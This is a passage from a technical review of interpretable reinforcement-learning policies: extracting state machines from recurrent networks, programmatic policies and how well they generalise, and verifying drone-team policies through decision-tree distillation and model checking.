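Inserting the codes in step 3, as Koul and colleagues do, matters for fidelity because anything the network carries to the next step then has to pass through them. Earlier methods clustered a network's memory vectors and built a separate machine from the clusters, while the network kept using its full memory. Li and colleagues show how this can mislead. They read a discrete code off a network that kept its continuous memory, on a version of the grasp-and-place task that requires two bits. The code held only 1.06 bits because the continuous memory still carried some of the history.

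The table from step 5 contains only the combinations that came up in the recorded runs. For a new combination, the altered network would still compute an action, but the table would have no entry.

### Tests with a known answer

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on problems where they knew the smallest correct machine. In one family, the environment moves between four hidden modes, and the agent has to take the action that matches the current mode. In the Amnesia version, each observation reveals the mode. In Blind, the observations are useless and the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, it has to count steps to know when an observation is informative. They tested four code sizes on each version, and the method recovered the minimal machine in 11 of 12 cases. Before minimisation, the four Tracker machines had between 23 and 91 states. Three of them shrank to the correct 10, while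 the fourth still had 50 and was 98% accurate.

Another test used seven standard rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. One rule accepts a string if it has an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. A machine needs four states for this, one for each combination of odd and even. With a 16-number code, the method found 316 states and reduced them to four. With an 8-number code, accuracy was 96% and the minimised machine had 115 states. Minimisation does not merge states whose behaviour conflicts anywhere, so a few scattered errors can prevent dozens of merges. A large machine may therefore result from a poor extraction rather than a complicated policy.

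### Six Atari games

For Atari, the input was the screen image, and nobody knew in advance what the machines should look like. Each memory code had 64 or 128 numbers, each with three possible values. Even 64 such numbers allow about 3 × 10^30 combinations, but the networks used at most a few thousand. The table gives the ranges over four code sizes.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before → after minimising | Symbols before → after |
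|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 → 3–4 | 371–374 → 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 → 24–33 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 → 13–14 | 1,167–2,605 → 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 → 8–11 | 1,514–1,874 → 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 → 6–12 | 1,457–1,921 → 27–35 |

In four games the machine scored the same as the network or nearly the same. In Breakout it lost almost half the score because it failed to press the fire button, which the player must do to continue after clearing the first board. The machine waited until time ran out because the bottlenecks reconstructed this moment badly. The moment is rare in the training data, even though Koul and colleagues had added random actions to the recorded games to make the data more varied.

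The Freeway machine had one state, "up", so the network always moved the player straight ahead. The Bowling machine had only one symbol, so the screen had no influence on the actions. It played a fixed opening sequence and then repeated a loop, which Koul and colleagues note isn't obvious from watching it play. The Pong machine didn't seem to use its memory. Each symbol determined the next state regardless of the current one, as in the Mountain Car table, and the three states stood for the three actions. The machines for the other three games appeared to use both memory and observations.

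### What minimising hides

Three years later, two of the same researchers argued that the small machines were poorly suited to providing explanations. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, show four Pong screens that have nothing obvious in common to a person but all lead to the same state of a minimised machine. Minimisation preserves the machine's recorded behaviour, but it merges states regardless of whether they mean similar things.

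The gaps in the table make this worse. One of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines had 383 states and 369 symbols, so its table has 141,327 cells, and the recorded games can have filled only a small fraction of them. The 1959 minimising procedure was designed for incomplete tables and can fill the blanks in whatever way allows the most merging. In a table this empty, almost any two states with the same action can merge, which is probably why so many Pong machines end up with one state per action.

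The grouping can also be arbitrary. Li and colleagues point out that state A may be compatible with B, and B with C, while A and C conflict. B can then join either A or C, and the two resulting machines may be equally small, with nothing in the network to favor one explanation over the other.

Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the large machine and simplify only its drawing. They replace each unbranched run of states with a single arrow marked with the run's length, merge parallel arrows, unroll loops the policy goes through only once, and collapse the warm-up at the start of a game. This leaves the **decision points**, the states from which different observations lead to different next states. For each decision point, they compare two screens that lead down different branches and calculate which pixels contributed most to the difference.

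They then test whether the decision matters, in a step they call functional pruning. They remove one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and send the agent down the most common branch instead. If the agent still scores about as well, they leave the branch out. The table shows some of the results, with one code size per task.

| Task | States | Decision points | After pruning | After minimising instead | Score, original → pruned |
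|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 500 → 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 | −77.1 → −80.7 |
| LunarLander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 | 204.9 → 197.3 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 21 → 21 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 100 → 100 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 3,060 → 3,080 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 1,820 → 1,820 |

Boxing is the clearest case against minimising. The original machine was a sequence of 1,274 states with no branches, while the minimised one had 19 states, all of them decision points. A reader of the smaller machine would wrongly conclude that the agent was constantly reacting to its opponent. On LunarLander, minimising also cut the score from 204.9 to 147, a larger drop than pruning caused. Landings vary between episodes, so the agent probably ran into some of the blanks the procedure had filled in arbitrarily.

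In Pong, the simplified drawing had one real decision point, which the agent reached once per round and which led to one of three loops. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd- and even-numbered rounds, and the branch depended on that difference. The pixel comparison highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could wrongly suggest that the agent was choosing a shot. The agent still won 21–0 with only one branch left. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who picks between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is odd or even.

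Removing every decision point from the seven Atari policies studied did not lower their scores. Repeating the analysis with a stronger learning algorithm, whose agent scored over 380,000 on Seaquest instead of 2,580, also left no decision points.

Pruning changes the policy, however, so the pruned machine is not a faithful copy of the network. The Pong network did respond to the ball's position, and pruning shows that this response was useless for the score. That result also depends on the Atari games being deterministic, meaning that the same actions always produce the same game, so a memorised sequence of actions can play them well. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a network doesn't have to learn such a sequence just because one exists.

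Determinism may also explain why Pong seemed to need no memory in 2018 and no observations in 2021. If every game unfolds the same way, the step number and the screen contain the same information. A policy that counts steps then produces the same records as one that recognises screens, so a table built from those records is consistent with either policy.

The method did best on two small control tasks with varied starting positions. On cart-pole, the pruned machine mainly alternates between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity is above a clear threshold, but switching back depends on both velocity and angle. On LunarLander, pruning left 230 decision points, and nobody could summarise them. On randomised versions of the Atari games, each episode produced mostly new states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that their method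 may be inadequate there, or that the networks store a large number of separate routines and pick the nearest match.

In *A2*, Lu and Liu (2019) had run into a similar problem with an underwater platform whose thrusters are weaker than the currents. Their minimised machine was still too large to give any insight, so they kept only the states that the network visited under many different currents. In about 70% of test episodes, the platform cycled between a few of these states, each of which ran the thrusters at their limit. The cycle resembles a known technique in control engineering, but Lu and Liu say they still can't fully understand the network.

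### Symbols that only a network can compute

Even a machine with three states and ten symbols explains only part of an Atari policy. Its table might contain the rule "on symbol 7, go to state 2", but the table doesn't specify which screens count as symbol 7. The agent determines that by running the image through four layers of a neural network and then through the bottleneck's encoder. A person can't do this by hand, so the whole policy isn't simulatable in Lipton's sense. It isn't decomposable either, because "symbol 7" has no meaning of its own. Koul and colleagues say that they had not worked out what the symbols or states meant for any of the Atari policies.

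Danesh and colleagues explain this hidden part post hoc by comparing pixels, and the Pong example shows how easily people can misread those comparisons. The problem is much smaller on cart-pole, because the raw observation is four named numbers and a scatter plot shows which values produce which symbol. Atari agents can also work from named objects instead of pixels, as some readable game-playing programs do.

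A reader can still learn some things from the machine without knowing what the symbols mean. For example, if the table has only one symbol, the screen didn't affect the actions, whatever the encoder does.

### Smaller machines for checking

More recent work often extracts machines mainly so that a computer can check them, and only secondarily for human readers. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) reuses Koul and colleagues' bottlenecks for planning when the agent can't see the full state. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bottlenecks, partly because each extra three-valued number triples the number of possible states. Its extraction network chooses from a fixed list of memory states, whose length the researcher sets in advance. The network can also move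 between states at random with learned probabilities, which the rounded codes don't allow.

Each of their problems is a complete mathematical model with a finite list of observations. They can therefore query the extraction network for the action and next state in every combination of memory state and observation, so the machine has a defined response to each one. A verification tool then calculates the machine's exact expected return, whereas they could only estimate the original network's return by simulation.

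Three memory states were enough for a state machine to come close to the network on all seven problems in the main comparison. In a problem called evade, with 314,000 states, the network reached its target with a probability of about 0.85 and the machine with 0.84. In a drone problem, the probabilities were 0.61 and 0.58. But the action in each memory state also depends on the observation. Evade has about 158,000 possible observations, so the machine's full table could have some 474,000 entries, far too many to read.

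Harder problems need more memory. Hudák and colleagues also trained single policies to handle thousands of variants of an environment. In one of these tasks, the performance gap between the state machine and the network grew as the network improved. The gap disappeared when they let the extraction network keep continuous memory, so the memory limit had caused it.

Koul and colleagues' method needs a vector that the network passes from step to step, and a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, doesn't have one. Hudák and colleagues' method doesn't need the vector, because it learns only from recorded observations and actions. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) also uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Its method feeds the network chosen sequences and assigns two of them to the same state if the outputs agree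 after every continuation tested so far. The tasks were formal languages, similar to the strings of 0s and 1s above, not control problems.

Training a policy with discrete memory from the start would avoid extraction, but it is difficult. Koul and colleagues couldn't get good Atari scores that way. Li and colleagues trained such policies to imitate an expert, including on two standard memory tests where the agent sees a cue and has to use it after a delay. In 87 of 192 runs, the policy learned to store the information it needed. None of 32 runs succeeded when the agent had to hold two or three bits for 100 steps.

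### A parking controller with three modes

Inala and colleagues avoid both the network and the unnamed symbols. They search for a state machine directly, using measurements with names, and the machine they find is the policy that acts. Their main example is a car that has to get out of a parking space between two other cars. The agent sets a velocity and a steering angle, where positive angles steer left. The machine they print has three working modes:

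| Mode | Velocity | Steering | Switches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: forward and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | mode 2 if the car in front is within 0.31; mode 3 if x ≤ −1.13 |
| 2: backward and right | −2.0 | −0.09 | mode 1 if the car behind is within 0.33 |
| 3: forward and right | 1.6 | −0.35 | the end if θ ≤ 1.58 |

The car starts in mode 1 and pulls forward until it nearly touches the car in front. It then reverses until it is close to the car behind and pulls forward again, moving further out of the space each round. Once its sideways position x drops to −1.13, the car is clear, and mode 3 straightens it. The angle θ is the car's heading, and 1.58 is almost exactly a quarter turn (π/2 ≈ 1.571), the direction of the lane.

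Midway between the two parked cars, the agent may need to go forward or backward. The distances alone don't determine which, so the policy uses its current mode to decide. Using modes also keeps the policy short, because a tighter space only requires more rounds of the same two. Inala and colleagues searched for the machine on spaces of 12 to 13.5 metres and tested it on spaces of 11 to 12 metres, where the agent got out safely every time. The neural policies they trained for comparison did well on the wider spaces but not on the narrower ones. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* later repeated the experiment to re-examine this contrast.

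### How the parking machine learns

Searching for the state machine by adjusting all its numbers at once failed even on the training spaces. Inala and colleagues instead split the work between a teacher and a student. The teacher is a collection of plans rather than a neural network. There is one plan for each of several starting situations, and each is a fixed list of actions with durations, such as "forward and left for 1.5 seconds, then backward and right for 1 second". Plans contain no tests or loops, so gradient methods can improve them, given the equations of the car's motion. The student is the state machine, which has to reproduce all the plans with a few modes.

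The two take turns:

```
teacher: for each start, maximise  λ × reward(plan) + log P(plan | student)
student: maximise  sum over all plans of log P(plan | student)
```

P(plan | student) is the probability that the current student would produce the plan. The student's numbers are probability distributions during training so that this probability can be computed. The second term in the teacher's line favours plans that the student can already nearly produce. Without it, the teacher might leave one space in three moves and a similar space in five quite different ones, and no small machine could reproduce both. PROPEL addresses the same problem in racing by keeping its teacher close to the current program.

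On its turn, the student alternates between two steps. First, it estimates the probability that each segment of each plan belongs to each mode. In one printed example, a segment belongs to one mode with probability 0.65 and to another with probability 0.35. Then it sets each mode's action to the average of the segments' actions, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose one segment with a steering angle of 0.40 certainly belongs to mode 1, and another with an angle of 0.25 belongs to it with probability 0.5. Mode 1's steering angle becomes (0.40 + 0.5 × 0.25) / 1.5 = 0.35. To find the switching conditions, the student searches greedily for tests that become true when a segment ends and not earlier.

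In the same example, the teacher's plans earned the best possible reward of 0 from the start. The student scored −0.30 and −0.36 on two starting situations after the first round, and −0.15 and −0.04 after the second. Between the rounds, the teacher's plans changed to suit the student without losing any reward.

### Editing the machine, and its limits

To show that the parking policy is interpretable, Inala and colleagues edited it by hand. They raised the steering angle in mode 1 from 0.35 to its maximum of 0.5, and in a further edit they lowered both distance thresholds to 0.1 so that the car uses more of the space before changing direction. The plotted routes changed accordingly. A network can't be edited this way because it has no single number for how close to get to the car in front. But Inala and colleagues had designed the method, so their edits don't show whether anyone else would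 find the right number to change.

The machine can also be slower than a network. On a version of Mountain Car with varying engine power, Inala and colleagues' two-mode machine took an average of about 169 steps to reach the flag, compared with 99 for a neural policy. With weaker engines than in training, the machine took 290 steps and the network took 215. The machine's readable form may not be the cause, since the search rewarded reaching the goal safely, not quickly. On a simulated swimmer, the machine was faster, covering 10 units in about 35 seconds, compared with 45 for the network.

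Inala and colleagues needed only two to four modes for each of their eight tasks. The number of ways to connect modes grows exponentially with the number of modes, and they say that larger machines would require different algorithms. A policy can do more with a few modes if each mode is more complex. In *Program Machine Policy* (2023), each mode is a readable program, and a separate high-level policy chooses which program runs next. A reader then has to understand both the programs and the switches between them.

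## Do programs generalise better than networks?

A common claim in this field is that programs cope better with new situations than neural policies do. Inala and colleagues call their version "inductive generalization", meaning that a policy that captures a repeating behaviour can handle tasks that need any number of repetitions. Experiments support the claim: the state machine for parking got out of tighter spaces than it had trained on, and the racing program finished four unfamiliar tracks on which the network crashed. The network, which Verma and colleagues trained on Aalborg, crashed after 1,688 metres on one new track and 3,232 metres on another. The program finished both, with laps of about 3:17 and 3:20.

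If programs do generalise better than networks, that could partly make up for the lower returns of readable policies. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues reran three influential experiments in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* and concluded that much of the programs' advantage came from how researchers had trained the networks. Two of the experiments are the racing and parking tasks, and the third comes from a system called LEAPS. The paper's first version, published in 2025 as *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, gives figures for each rerun.

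### LEAPS and the Karel grid

In the Karel world, an agent moves around a grid with walls and picks up or puts down markers. It has five actions, such as "move" and "turn left", and five yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the square ahead is clear. A small language combines these with "if", "while" and "repeat". In ordinary notation, a program that climbs a staircase until it reaches a marker can be this short:

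```
while there is no marker here:
    turn left
    move
    turn right
    move
```

The program doesn't mention the length of the staircase, so it works on a staircase of any size.

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, wanted to find such programs from reward alone, with no teacher and no sketch. To make the search easier, they first built a space in which neighbouring points stand for programs that behave alike. LEAPS works as follows:

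1. Generate 50,000 random programs and run them from random starting positions.
2. Train one network to turn a program into a vector of numbers and another to turn the vector back into a program. The training objective has three parts: the rebuilt program should have the same text as the original, it should behave the same way, and a third network should be able to predict the original's actions from the vector.
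3. For a new task, draw a batch of vectors, turn each one into a program, run the programs and record their rewards.
4. Draw the next batch from around the best vectors, and repeat.

The networks help to find the program but are not used to run it. In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) later questioned whether the learned space is needed, and compared it with the space of programs that the programming language defines.

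Trivedi and colleagues trained on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids, then tested two of the tasks, a staircase and a maze, on 100 × 100 grids. The LEAPS programs achieved the maximum score of 1.00 on both. Neither of the two networks tested scored above 0.04.

Those low scores are weaker evidence of poor transfer than they appear. One network took the whole grid as input and couldn't run on a larger one, so Trivedi and colleagues retrained it from scratch on the larger grid. Its two zeros therefore show that it failed to learn on a large grid, not that it failed to transfer. The other network was recurrent and had the same perceptions as the programs. On the staircase, it scored only 0.13 even on the small grid, so it had little skill to transfer. Its only clear failure of transfer was on the maze, where its score fell from 1.00 to 0.04.

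### Cars that drive more slowly

For the racing task, Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the reward made the network generalise poorly. A network that learns to drive as fast as its training track allows will probably be too fast for sharper bends on other tracks. They kept the 29 sensors and learning algorithm of the 2018 experiment, but changed one weight in the reward from 1.0 to 0.5 so that the network would learn to drive more slowly.

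Networks trained with the original reward crashed on all the test tracks. With the cautious reward, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete laps of G-Track-1, the easier training track. Of those 13, 76% also finished G-Track-2 and 69% finished E-Road. Only four of 15 networks learned Aalborg, the harder training track, but all four finished both of its test tracks.

The percentages exclude networks that never learned the training track. When these are included, about a third of the 30 networks finished G-Track-2. By contrast, all three runs of the program search produced programs that finished the test tracks. Cautious networks can transfer, but it takes several attempts to train one that learns even the training track.

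The 2018 acceleration program fits this account. It doesn't slow down before bends, so it presumably gets around unfamiliar ones because its target engine speed is low enough. If so, its slow driving, which seemed to be a drawback of making the policy readable, is also why it transfers.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that if the search found faster programs, they would not transfer, but this was not tested. The later PROPEL programs were faster than the original programs, and Verma and colleagues report that they crashed much less often than networks on unseen tracks, with tree policies in between. Verma and colleagues also write that generalisation "still leaves much room for improvement", which is compatible with the conjecture but hardly confirms it.

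### Fewer inputs and a shorter memory

For Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues used a plain network with no recurrent memory. Its inputs were the same perceptions the programs use and the agent's last action. The last action matters because an agent going up a staircase and one going down can have identical perceptions. They trained 30 networks per task on small grids and tested each from ten starting positions on 100 × 100 grids. The table compares their scores with the small-grid scores that Trivedi and colleagues reported.

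| Task | LEAPS program, small grid | Recurrent network, small grid | Plain network with last action, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb a staircase | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Find the way through a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add markers to marked squares | 0.81 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Collect markers from four corners | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Collect a marker from every square | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

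On the four-corner task, the plain network did better on the large grid than LEAPS did on the small one. On the last task the network failed to transfer, scoring 0.59 on the small grid and 0.04 on the large one. The test stopped after 10,000 steps, and a grid of about 10,000 squares needs roughly a move and a pick-up for each, so even a perfect policy would have collected only about half the markers. The step limit therefore can't account for a score as low as 0.04.

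Sparse inputs alone can't explain the improvement, because the recurrent network in the 2021 experiment already had them. The rerun also replaced the recurrent memory with a single remembered action, used training settings selected from a wide sweep, and included every possible combination of agent and goal positions for three of the tasks. It shows that a network can transfer to much larger Karel grids, but not which of these changes caused the improvement.

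*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) provides independent evidence that a long memory can hurt. It studies a version of the children's game "hot and cold" in which an agent on an endless grid learns after each move only whether it got closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). The agent starts within three steps of the goal in training and 50 steps away in the main test.

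Their policy is a look-up table that records, for every recent history of moves and answers that can occur in training, how often each action was the best one. They calculated the table by listing the possible histories rather than by trial-and-error learning. Histories of one or two steps contained too little information about the direction of the goal, and four steps worked best. With longer histories the agent made more mistakes, because it kept encountering histories that were missing from the table and then had to move at random. Each additional step multiplies the number of possible histories by up to eight (four moves times two answers), so training near the goal covers a smaller share of them.

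Mustakim and Lehnert also prove an upper limit on how much return a policy loses in a new task. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the agent visits its internal states with random frequencies, one term in that limit is the share of test steps spent in states the agent never met in training:

```
unfamiliar share = (n − 1) / (T + n − 1)
```

Here n is the number of states the agent distinguishes and T is the number of training steps. With 1,000 training steps, the share is about 1% for 11 states and 50% for 1,001 states. Another term falls as n grows, because an agent with too few states can't tell apart situations that need different actions. The best number of states is therefore an intermediate one.

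This argument applies equally to programs and networks. A short program usually distinguishes few states and a recurrent network usually distinguishes very many, but a researcher can reduce the network's number by restricting its inputs and memory.

### Parking again

In the parking task, the state machines did better on one measure and the networks on another. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks on wide spaces, then tested each on 100 starting positions in wide spaces and 100 in tighter ones.

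| Result | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts solved | 26% | 86% |
| Test starts solved | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that solved all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The two forms have nearly equal average success on the tighter spaces. The state machines' success rate fell much less between training and testing, but it also started much lower, since most of them couldn't get out of the wider spaces either.

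The bottom two rows matter more to an engineer who can train many policies and keep the best. Two state machines parked successfully every time in both the training spaces and the tighter ones. Six networks were also perfect in the training spaces, but each failed at least once in the tighter ones. This is the best evidence in the three reruns that programs generalise better, though it rests on two machines. The original result also needs qualifying, because Inala and colleagues' machine succeeded every time but most attempts to reproduce such a machine failed.

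The two kinds of policy also learned from different signals. The original task had only a safety check, so Rajabpour and colleagues invented a reward for the networks, with a large bonus for getting out and a large penalty for unsafe actions. A different reward might have produced more careful networks, as it did in racing.

### What the program form contributes

The later version of the study, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, proposes two conditions for transfer. The policy's form must be able to express a solution that works in the new situations ("expressivity"), and the training method must be able to find it ("discoverability"). In the three benchmarks, both programs and networks could express such a solution. Changing the reward or the inputs made that solution easier for gradient methods to find.

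A policy's form can prevent it from expressing a general solution for reasons unrelated to programs. The network that took a whole Karel grid as input had a fixed number of inputs, so it couldn't act on a larger grid. Researchers in planning face the same difficulty when they look for one policy that solves every problem of a certain kind. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) explains that such a policy can't just assign a named action to each state, because the actions change with the number of objects. It adds that a general policy need not be optimal and often can't be, which agrees with the finding that slower cars transfer better.

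Replacing a network with a program changes several things at once. The designers of the programming language decide which inputs a program can test, and a search biased towards short programs will use only a few of them. Imperfect optimisation may then keep the program from specialising in its training task. If the network receives every input, retains all past inputs and is trained to maximise speed, comparing it with the program can't show which of these differences produced the transfer.

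### A maze that needs a search

Rajabpour and colleagues also propose a task on which they expect programs to have a real advantage. In the ordinary Karel maze, an agent can eventually reach the goal by following the wall on its right, without remembering where it has been. Their sparse maze has corridors two squares wide, so wall-following no longer works reliably. To find the shortest path, an agent has to keep track of which squares it has visited and which it still has to try. Programs do this with standard data structures such as stacks and queues, which are hard for networks to learn.

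A recurrent network trained on mazes of 20 × 20 squares averaged 0.09 out of 1 on them over 30 runs, and 0.11 on mazes of 100 × 100. The program came from FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly writes new versions of a program and an automatic test scores them. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that examines all squares one step from the start, then all squares two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. This program, from a single run of FunSearch, scored 1.00 on both sizes.

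Breadth-first search examines squares in an order that no walking agent could follow, since the next square on its list may be on the other side of the maze. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm assumes the agent can "jump around". The program they print makes these jumps on a map, planning the whole route before the agent moves. The instructions to the language model included how to read the position of every wall and of the goal. However, they describe the task as one for an agent that senses only the squares around it.

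The program therefore had far more information than a network with local perceptions, which is the kind of mismatch they criticise in earlier work. The experiment does show that a language model can find an algorithm that works on mazes of any size. To test whether the program form causes the difference, researchers would have to give both policies the map or confine both to local perceptions. With only local perceptions, a program could still use a stack to walk back along its path from a dead end.

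### Transfer and readability

The plain Karel network scores 1.00 on grids far larger than those it trained on, but its weights are no easier to read than those of a network that fails on the larger grids. So good transfer is not evidence that a policy is readable, or that the agent follows a rule a person would recognise.

However, sparse inputs help with both. With five yes-or-no perceptions and five possible last actions, the Karel network can receive at most 160 inputs after its first step. Running it on all of them would give an exact table of its policy with 160 rows. Every input in the table would have a plain meaning, and a short decision tree might summarise the rows. A network that takes the whole grid as input has far too many possible inputs to list this way.

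Whether or not programs transfer better on average, a readable policy can also help people predict where transfer will fail, as Marton and colleagues' grid-puzzle tree did.

Trivedi and colleagues tested readability more directly by asking people without expert knowledge to improve LEAPS programs that had scored poorly on three tasks. Three edits raised the reward by an average of 97.1%, and five edits by 125%. The paper's acknowledgements list three participants, so the result is weak evidence of how well most readers would do.

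## Verifying a tree in place of a network

The proofs about VIPER's trees established things that test runs had missed. So one idea for a network that is too hard to verify directly is to copy it into a tree and verify that instead. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* tries this on a team of simulated drones whose networks send each other messages.

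### From drone networks to a model checker

The drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets. Each drone can detect targets only within two squares, but it can send one of 128 signals to any drone within eight. The main results are for teams of five. The researchers proceed as follows:

1. Convert what each drone observes and receives into 50 named features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range.
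2. Let the trained networks act for 1,000 episodes, record 100,000 pairs of a state and an action, and fit a tree for each drone with CART.
3. Measure how often tree and network choose the same action on 20,000 further pairs.
4. Translate the trees into the input language of PRISM, a model checker. This is a program that calculates the exact probability of an event in a random process.
5. Ask PRISM for the probability of each event of interest, such as a collision.

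At depth 15, with about 1,800 tests per tree, the trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of the held-out pairs. Going to depth 20 raised this only to 98.3% and more than doubled the number of tests. Using the 14 raw observation numbers instead of the named features lowered agreement at depth 15 to 78.2%, probably because an axis-aligned test can't calculate a distance from coordinates.

PRISM can't handle five drones at once, because the number of joint states is too large. The researchers therefore check the drones two at a time and add up the collision probabilities of all ten pairs. The sum can overstate the team's risk but can't understate it, provided that each pair's probability is correct. To calculate that probability, they replace the other drones with a statistical model of how drones usually move, estimated from another 1,000 episodes. They also make each tree slightly random,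 because the network doesn't always take the same action in the states that reach a given leaf. On average, a tree takes its chosen action about 94% of the time and a random one otherwise. PRISM's results are exact for the resulting model, which only approximates how five trees would fly together.

### What the trees achieved

The trees met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The table shows nine of the requirements. The researchers checked some of the findings by simulating 10,000 episodes with the original networks, and the last column shows the results of those simulations.

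| Requirement | Limit | Trees, from PRISM | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Any boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum distance always kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| Team always in contact | at least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
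| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Drones take different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% | – |

The study gives no return for the trees. The nearest substitute is the share of episodes in which the drones capture all the targets, which was 4.4 percentage points lower for the trees than for the networks. (The study also reports a 73.8% success rate for the networks, presumably under a different definition of success.)

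### What the proof says about the networks

If the trees and networks start in the same state, they follow the same path until they first disagree. After that, the networks may reach states that the trees would never have reached, and the proof says nothing certain about what happens there. In the worst case, every disagreement leads to a collision. With H steps per episode and a disagreement rate of ε per step, this gives

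```
P(networks collide) ≤ P(trees collide) + H × ε
```

For H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the right-hand side is about 420%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the bound is useless, as the researchers acknowledge. Strictly, the second term should be five times larger, because any of the five drones can be the one that disagrees. Even without that correction, ε would have to be below 0.0035% to keep the bound under the 1% collision limit. That is less than one disagreement in 20,000 pairs, so even a perfect score on the held-out set couldn't show that ε is low enough.

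This is why the researchers also simulated the networks. On the three safety requirements they compared, the networks' results were within 0.6 points of the trees'. The simulation is good evidence that the networks rarely collide, but the researchers could have run it without building any trees.

They also report that only 7% of the disagreements were in states where another drone was within two squares, and offer this as the reason the safety results match so well. But this is reassuring only if drones spend more than 7% of their time that close together. If drones spend 1% of their time there, the trees are much less faithful near a collision than elsewhere.

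The result for the trees also has a weakness. The researchers put the error from the statistical model of the other drones at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, so the total error for a team of seven, which has 21 pairs, could reach 1.68 points. Adding this to their estimated collision probability of 0.41% gives about 2.1%, twice the limit, although they write that the probability stays well below 1%. The same calculation for five drones gives 1.1%.

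The simplest way to make a proof about the trees apply to the drones is to have the trees control them. Keeping the networks in control would require a bound on their disagreement with the trees over all relevant states, not just a sample. Each leaf of a tree covers a region of states where the tree always takes the same action, so a network verifier could search that region for any state where the network outputs a different action. If it found none in any leaf the drones can reach, every proof about the trees would also hold for the networks.

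Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe checks of a single decision like this as the most mature part of network verification, though the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with network size. The drones' networks are recurrent, which adds a difficulty because the verifier would also need to know which memories can occur. Marzari and colleagues list recurrent policies and teams of agents as open problems.

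### Proofs about a tree that acts

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, avoid the question of transfer by verifying trees that control the agent directly. Their verifier starts with a region containing every possible starting state and splits it along the tree's tests, so that each piece has a single action. It then applies the equations of motion to each piece, enlarging the result where it can't compute it exactly, and repeats this for every step. If no piece leaves the safe area, this proves the tree safe. Otherwise, the method traces the pieces that leave back to earlier states, trains the tree further from there and verifies it again.

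On the continuous version of Mountain Car, a tree counted as safe if it reached the flag within 200 steps from every starting position. None of the 12 original trees was safe. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs produced a safe tree, and the average return rose from 84 to 92. Retraining from ordinary starting positions produced a safe tree in 46 runs, so the traced-back states helped, but most of the improvement came from repeated training and checking.

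Their cart-pole results show that ordinary testing can miss rare failures. One VIPER tree had a nearly perfect average return but failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start. A proof covering only the first ten steps, like the one by Bastani and colleagues, would also miss the problem. König and colleagues verified six high-scoring trees for ten steps but none for 200. Retraining extended the proofs from an average of 64 steps to at least 93, at which point most runs had run out of memory, but it lowered the average return from 496 to 423.

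These proofs don't depend on fidelity to any network, but they do assume that the equations of motion are correct.

### Checkable but not readable

PRISM took 52 minutes to check the five-drone team. The team's trees are far too large for a person to see from them why collisions are rare. The researchers call the full trees "verifiable artifacts" and suggest that auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. Such an extract can explain a particular danger, but it leaves out nearly all of the policy.

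A policy can also be readable but hard to check. Qiu and Zhu's maze program is short, but a verifier would have to analyse the neural networks behind each skill as well as the program.

If a copy has to be small enough to read in full, the designer has to decide which of the network's actions are most important to get right.

### Weighting mistakes by money

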